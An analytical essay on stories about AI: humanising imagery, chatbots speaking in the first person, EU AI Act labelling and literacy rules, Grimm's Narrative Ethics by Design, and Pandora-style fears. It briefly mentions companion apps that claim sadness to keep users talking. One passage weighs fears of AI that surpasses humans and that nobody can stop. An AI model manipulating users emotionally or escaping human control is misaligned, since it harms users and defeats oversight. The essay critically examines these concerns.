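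The usual pictures of AI have similar problems. According to a 2023 report by Kanta Dihal and Tania Duarte, which Laue summarises, they show humanoid robots, blue mechanical brains and variations on Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. If a robot's hand replaces Adam's, the picture presents the machine as a living creature and its maker as a god. The pictures leave out the engineers, data centres and customers. Grimm's own contrast draws slightly on this imagery, because she puts "robot" opposite the human body, although ChatGPT has no robot body.

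Laue also summarises the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley's explanation of why people humanise things. They want to understand and control their surroundings, they want social contact, and the object resembles a person in its face, movement or voice. Of these factors, designers control only the resemblance. If Epley is right, a human-like design will affect lonely people most, and a talking companion might also help them most.

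### When the machine says "I"

Chatbots produce a persona in conversation, so they don't depend on advertisers for one. In Heidelberg University's *In Conversation* (2025), the linguists Ekkehard Felder and Marcel Kückelhaus describe questioning Google's Gemini and a September 2024 version of ChatGPT. Kückelhaus began by asking what humanity fears most about AI. ChatGPT answered like an encyclopaedia and took a long time to refer to itself, while Gemini immediately used "I" and "we", sometimes with "we" meaning human beings. Gemini also produced the sentence "I am aware that I'm not a human being", though people normally reserve the word "aware" for conscious beings.

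Foidl (2026), in *Eine verschwimmende Grenze?*, builds a theory on this contradiction. Linguists rank expressions by how animate they are, and "I" and "you" rank highest. When a chatbot denies having had a childhood, it still says "I", which suggests a living speaker even though the sentence denies there is one. Foidl calls this the de-animation paradox. In January 2026, 23 master's students in Austria each spent about 20 minutes working with a chatbot on an account of their own language history, then answered seven open questions, including how they would classify the AI. In the conversations, students and chatbots together made the AI appear animate, but in the questionnaires the students distanced themselves from that impression.

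Foidl concludes that dialogue itself prevents people from treating a responsive partner as inanimate. That is a broad claim to base on 23 conversations, and grammar is an uncertain guide to belief, since people also say "you" to objects they know are inanimate, such as printers. The questionnaires suggest that the students still knew they were talking to a machine. Neither Foidl nor the Heidelberg linguists compared a chatbot that says "I" with one that gives the same answers impersonally, so we can't tell from their work how much trust, disclosure or attachment the wording causes.

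The Heidelberg linguists disagree about the danger. Kückelhaus thinks people already trust these models too much, partly because a reader can check whether a human author is qualified but can't tell what a chatbot's answer draws on. Felder replies that students should judge a claim on its merits, whoever makes it, and that chatbots might encourage this. Many chatbots now link to the web pages they use, which somewhat weakens Kückelhaus's point, though readers still have to open them.

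### Does the argument need machines without minds?

Grimm and her co-editors write that it hardly matters whether artificial systems can really act, feel or be conscious, because what counts is that people often see them that way and build them into their lives. Within a page of this, the editors also object to the verb "interact", which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues use for AI systems and their users. In the editors' view, such systems do not behave, because they do not make the kind of decisions that presuppose consciousness, so "operate" would be more accurate. This objection depends on whether the systems are conscious, which is the question the editors had set aside. It also achieves little, because they go on to say that people and systems influence each other, and that is what "interact" ordinarily means, even when the word is used of unconscious things such as chemicals.

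Their first position is the stronger one, and it can support most of the ethical case. A company that collects a child's secrets through a doll wrongs the child whether or not the doll has feelings. A bot that passes for a human employee deceives customers even if it is conscious, because it still isn't human. Heesen worries about the effect on users, that they will find it harder to switch off a system that says it would be sad.

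Other arguments do depend on the absence of a mind. Heesen holds that people in a conversation expect each other to mean what they say, and that AI can't meet this expectation because it has no inner life. In an interview with bvvp (2024), a German psychotherapists' association, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that if therapy apps work only by simulating feelings of their own, they will always be manipulative, because they appeal to a barely conscious tendency to humanise. Users can know that the app feels nothing and still respond emotionally. If the app did feel something, its expressions of sympathy might be honest, but the company would still have an interest in keeping the user talking, and the app's own interests would become a further moral question.

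There are reasons to leave open the possibility that AI systems are conscious. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, and a chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence either way, since developers train it in how to talk about itself. According to an interview with the computer scientist Karsten Wendland in heise online's *Missing Link*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, employs a researcher who looks for signs of consciousness in its models and considers their welfare. Wendland thinks that AI needs to be "de-romanticised". His view is compatible with such research, because developers can investigate whether a system has experiences without designing it to seem as if it does.

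### Convenience, comfort and disclosure

Human-like design has advantages. Heesen accepts that natural language makes technology easier to use, and that conversational agents help in education and matter to many people who feel lonely. In *Alexa, Please Show Some Emotion*, Wählisch (2025) recalls trying to report a fraudulent card payment to an automated telephone system and wishing for a more empathetic chatbot. Döveling (2026) notes in *KI-Chatbots* that young people in particular turn to chatbots with questions about mental health. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sogar die Macher wissen nicht, wie ihr Chatbot reagiert* (2025), the researcher Mengchen Dong says that constant availability is part of the appeal, but also warns against emotional attachment.

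Much of this benefit comes from speech and availability, which don't require a machine to pretend it has an inner life. In *Star Trek* the crew call a machine with a woman's voice "Computer", and Hennig and Hauptmann mention that Alexa's owners can choose the same word to activate it. Warmth is harder to separate from pretence, since a sympathetic reply to someone in distress almost inevitably sounds as if the machine feels sympathy. Warmth seems defensible where it helps the user with a problem they brought to the conversation, but that justification doesn't cover a companion that claims to be sad to stop someone leaving.

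Heesen's main practical demand is labelling, and EU law already contains part of it. Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty covers bots that pass for employees, but a companion app can comply and still tell users it loves them. If Foidl is right about the word "I", a notice on the screen should work better than a chatbot that says "I am an AI".

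## What would responsible storytelling about technology require?

In her 2019 essay, Grimm proposed her own story about technology, in which digitalisation serves the well-being of the community, everyone can help to shape it, and basic digital rights set its direction. This was her original Prometheus narrative, in which she stressed the Titan's solidarity with humans. She called its everyday version "from individuality to community" and wanted it to replace the belief that "every person is the architect of their own fortune", which ignores illness and accident.

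Grimm worries about how health trackers affect solidarity, but even they can fit this story. Chronically ill people can use them to share their experiences of a medicine and question its manufacturer's promises.

In the slides of *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung*, Grimm recommends a "golden digital middle way". She explains this as neither too much nor too little. She doesn't say of what, but the context suggests technology. Below this she lists AI based on values, secure basic rights (autonomy, freedom, privacy and justice), competition between providers, ethical training, and AI that is useful to citizens and doesn't treat people as machines.

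This is a list of aims, not a narrative in Müller and Grimm's sense, because nothing happens to anyone. The Prometheus of 2019 had a hero, a gift and an opponent, so it was much closer to a story people could retell.

### The middle way

The phrase recalls Aristotle, although Grimm doesn't name him on the slide. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a virtue of character as a mean between excess and deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness. The mean depends on the person and is not the arithmetical midpoint. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two too little, a trainer won't automatically prescribe six, because a champion wrestler needs more than a beginner. Aristotle adds that some acts, such as murder and theft, have no right amount.

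Grimm draws openly on Aristotle in her chapter in Mönig and colleagues, where she suggests his virtues, including courage, moderation, truthfulness and justice, as standards for teams that design technology. On an Aristotelian reading, the right amount of technology depends on the person and the purpose. For example, one care-home resident may want a fall sensor in her room, while another may find it intrusive.

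Grimm rarely says which professions should meet her demands. The table separates the demands she makes, alone or with co-authors, from the implications one can infer for storytelling.

| Group | Grimm's demands | Inferred for storytelling |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | No detailed demands, though one project tried to make media professionals more aware of ethical questions. | Name the organisations behind a system, and check a forecast before building a story on it. |
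| Advertisers | None addressed to them directly. | Show what a device records, and don't present it as a member of the family. |
| Developers | Involve the people affected, check data for bias, explain what the system does, and review it after launch. | Write scenarios from the viewpoint of people who never chose the product. |
| Teachers | Use films and literature to discuss moral conflicts, and include ethics in technical education. | Compare hopeful and fearful stories about the same technology. |
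| Politicians and public bodies | Pay for training so that companies don't control it, and don't let voluntary codes replace binding law. | Say what an innovation is for and who will bear its costs. |

Some evidence supports the inferred demand on journalists. *Die ethische Relevanz von KI-Diskursen* (Filipović and Lamers, 2022) summarises a 2018 study of 760 British news articles about AI. Sixty per cent of the articles dealt with industry products, initiatives or announcements, and industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one.

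Grimm comes closest to making a demand of advertisers in her 2025 list of values, where she includes counteracting the humanisation of AI under transparency. This answers a question she had left open in her lectures.

### KoFFI: interviews, a film and a questionnaire

KoFFI, short for "cooperative driver-vehicle interaction" in German, ran from November 2016 to January 2020 with funding from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. It dealt with cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and then hand control back to the driver. Kuhnert and Grimm (2020), in *Die Zusammenarbeit von Industrie, Ethik und Wissenschaft im Forschungsverbund*, describe two ethical tasks, which were to build data protection into the car and to consider how automation changes drivers' options and their understanding of themselves.

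The institute held narrative interviews with prospective users, in which people recount experiences instead of choosing from prepared answers. Grimm and Mönig report that interviewees saw the car as a private space where they could relax and have confidential conversations, and that they found the idea of a constantly listening car eerie and unpleasant. The guidelines therefore suggest letting drivers activate the voice assistant with a physical button and storing voice data locally in the car. Grimm and Mönig note that local storage goes beyond what the law requires, since the law also allows secure cloud storage.

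The guidelines also cover the stories researchers tell their test subjects. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a hidden person operates a car that seems to drive itself. In one test by Daimler, the driver wore a suit that looked like a car seat. Grimm and Mönig ask developers whether participants know about the deception and, if they learn of it only afterwards, what the team will do to prevent disappointment. They ask this in a 43-question self-assessment, which has no score and no right or wrong answers.

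There is much less to report about the film. On a project poster, Grimm and Mönig list an "ethical study to sensitise media makers" among the methods but give no separate findings for it, so it is unclear whether anyone in the media later portrayed automated driving differently.

The results on the poster concern the project itself. The partners became more aware of ethical questions, the ethicists understood the technology better, and the team produced a matrix of values and the questionnaire. The poster also calls the project "ethical by design". Mönig, who worked on KoFFI, calls it a successful example in her part of the text by Mönig and colleagues, citing the exchange with partners and the revision of the matrix. Neither the exchange nor the revision shows that the cars became safer, more private or easier to understand.

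### How stories enter the design of a product

Ethics by design means building ethical reflection into a technology's development from the start and re-evaluating the technology once it is in use. Grimm's version builds on value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman made known in the 1990s. It combines analysis of the values at stake, research with the people affected, and technical work.

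Grimm thinks that existing approaches neglect three things: how to find out which values people hold, how ethicists and developers should talk to each other, and how to develop scenarios. Stories are her remedy for all three, because "privacy" means little to a team until someone describes a situation in which a person loses it. Her model, Narrative Ethics by Design, has five phases. A fictional nanny app, which Grimm's team used in workshops with start-ups, can illustrate them, though the details here are invented:

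1. **Screening.** The team identifies the relevant values and laws and develops scenarios with those affected. Parents might want a live camera for safety, while babysitters object to being watched.
2. **Awareness and attitude.** The team goes through the stories from other people's points of view, such as that of a babysitter on camera all evening.
3. **Design.** The team traces the consequences of each option, and then the consequences of those. It also uses Greimas's character roles to ask whom the app helps and whom it obstructs.
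4. **Evaluation.** The team assesses the risks and considers alternatives, perhaps a call button in place of the camera.
5. **Optimisation.** The team works the results into a detailed design and tests prototypes.

Findings in any phase can send the team back to an earlier one.

Grimm, Tobias Keber and Michael Müller developed a version for young companies after interviewing 18 start-ups. The founders wanted to deal with ethical questions while founding a company or even before, using a method that fitted the business-model tools they already used. The workbook has six steps. A team begins with its "core story", which explains its aims and business idea, then works out its values, its vision, the people affected and its actions, and finally plans for continuous review.

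The institute also built software for researchers applying for funding. In ELSI-SAT, researchers answer 57 questions about a project and see its ethical and legal risks displayed as traffic lights. Its successor for health and care research puts less weight on scoring and adds cards with short narrative cases.

The evidence that any of this works is thin. The evaluation of ELSI-SAT found that users were open to such a tool, but their openness doesn't show what they did with it. In a proper test, some design teams would receive stories and others an ordinary checklist. Assessors who didn't know which teams had received stories would then compare the problems each team found and the changes it made.

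Grimm also overstates what narrative interviews can show when she writes that they capture people's actual attitudes and behaviour rather than socially desirable opinions. People choose what to tell and often embellish it. Even an accurate account of what people value does not settle what a designer should do, an objection Grimm accepts from her colleague Susanne Kuhnert. Grimm concedes that research on ethics by design has no well-founded method for reconciling the values people report with those that ethicists define.

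The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Mönig cites, worries that ethics by design assumes someone will build the system. Grimm and Mönig partly address this concern in their guidelines by asking teams to consider red lines. But a start-up that has already written its core story has a strong reason to conclude that there are none.

### Commandments and AI literacy

Grimm's institute also addresses users directly through its *10 Gebote der Digitalen Ethik* (Ten Commandments of Digital Ethics), short rules for young people such as revealing as little as possible about oneself and not measuring one's worth by likes. The rules are easy to teach, but they put the burden on the user. Grimm's own account of resignation suggests a limit to this approach, because users often can't refuse data collection without giving up the service.

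In her slides, Grimm makes AI literacy the overall goal and quotes the EU's AI Act in support. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI competently and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate.

The EU has since softened the duty. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*, 2026). Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

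Even the original duty covered only employees and others working on a company's behalf. It gives Grimm an argument for training staff, but not for the wider education she also wants in schools and universities. It also does not require anyone to learn how stories about AI work.

### Can a fearful story be true?

Calling a claim a Pandora narrative doesn't show it is false. The extinction story is the hardest case. In their introduction to *Mensch – Maschine revisited*, Grimm and colleagues trace it to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". In the play, human-like machines do dull factory work, rebel against their conditions and destroy humanity.

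The editors contrast this with a more sober present, in which industrial robots have changed how people work but have "fortunately" not wiped anyone out. They expect the coming years to bring robots that clean pedestrian zones, mow lawns in parks and greet visitors in public buildings. They see AI as extending what people can do, but they also fear that people could lose important skills.

A story's origin in fiction is not evidence against it, since novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before engineers made them possible. The record of factory robots and robot lawnmowers is also weak reassurance, because people who fear extinction are thinking of systems that surpass humans at planning and research and that nobody can stop.

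Some of the people building AI have warned of this possibility. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The editors quote the media scholar Andreas Sudmann, who observes that leading developers themselves invoke AI's catastrophic potential. Developers may have an interest in doing so, since a warning about a product's power also advertises it, but the warning could still be correct. The signatures don't show how likely extinction is, which has to be judged from evidence about what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

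Filipović and Lamers help explain why analyzing values can't settle such a dispute. Drawing on the sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele, they argue that opponents in conflicts over technology usually appeal to the same values but disagree about the risks. Nearly everyone thinks human survival matters, so the argument is about whether AI threatens it.

In Grimm's defence, she accepted some Pandora fears in 2018 and doubted others, rather than treating the label as a refutation. Filipović and Lamers add that values and culturally inspired fears can influence estimates of risk. Narrative analysis can therefore help identify where a forecast, including one of safety, relies more on a familiar plot than on evidence.

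The middle way faces a similar problem. A bridge will either hold or collapse, so the truth can't lie midway between those two predictions. A midpoint also moves whenever someone tells a more extreme story. Aristotle's mean avoids this second problem because it doesn't depend on what other people say, but it concerns feeling and action, not factual belief. A courageous person fears the right things to the right degree, which requires knowing how dangerous they are. Anyone following the middle way therefore needs to estimate the risk before deciding how to respond. Some uses of AI, such as generating images of child abuse, are wrong in any amount.

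### Is the counter-story a kind of advertising?

Grimm wants stories to anchor an ethical attitude emotionally. Advertisers also use characters and feelings to attach values to products, as Amazon did in commercials showing Alexa joining a family. The technique is just as persuasive when it serves a good cause. In their foreword to Mönig and colleagues, the volume's editors, Dirk Lanzerath and Aurélie Halsband, raise a related worry that designers practicing ethics by design may impose values on users who can't see those values.

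Ethical stories and commercials differ in how much freedom they leave the audience. Grimm and Mönig want stories to prompt insight without moralizing, and the tale of the self-driving car lets readers judge for themselves. A commercial succeeds only if viewers come to want the product. An audience should be able to tell who is speaking and why, check the factual claims, and reach a different conclusion. The car story does well on these points. The 2019 Prometheus narrative does less well because its moral is settled in advance, although Grimm published it under her own name and explained her purpose. A start-up's core story could easily fail, because the same text can serve as ethical reflection in the workshop and as marketing on the website.

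The literary scholar Hanna Meretoja, in *The Ethical Potential and Risks of Narratives*, offers a more explicit standard. She evaluates stories along six dimensions, which can be put as questions:

- Does the story expand or diminish people's sense of what is possible?
- Does it help or hinder individuals and cultures in understanding themselves?
- Does it help people to understand others as individuals, or does it reduce them to a category?
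- Does the common ground it creates include people or exclude them?
- Does it make people more or less aware of different perspectives?
- Does it explore an ethical question or reinforce dogma?

Meretoja intends these as continuums, to be applied with attention to context. With them, we can judge a story's quality separately from its optimism, which the labels Prometheus and Pandora don't allow. A story in which extinction is inevitable diminishes the sense of the possible, but one that shows when people could still have intervened expands it. A cheerful commercial in which no guest minds the microphone does little to make viewers aware of other perspectives. The self-driving car story does only partly well, because it explores a real question but reduces its victims to their beauty and learning.

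None of the six dimensions directly measures factual accuracy. A novel about extinction could give every character a voice, leave its moral question open and still have a plot that depends on a machine nobody could build.
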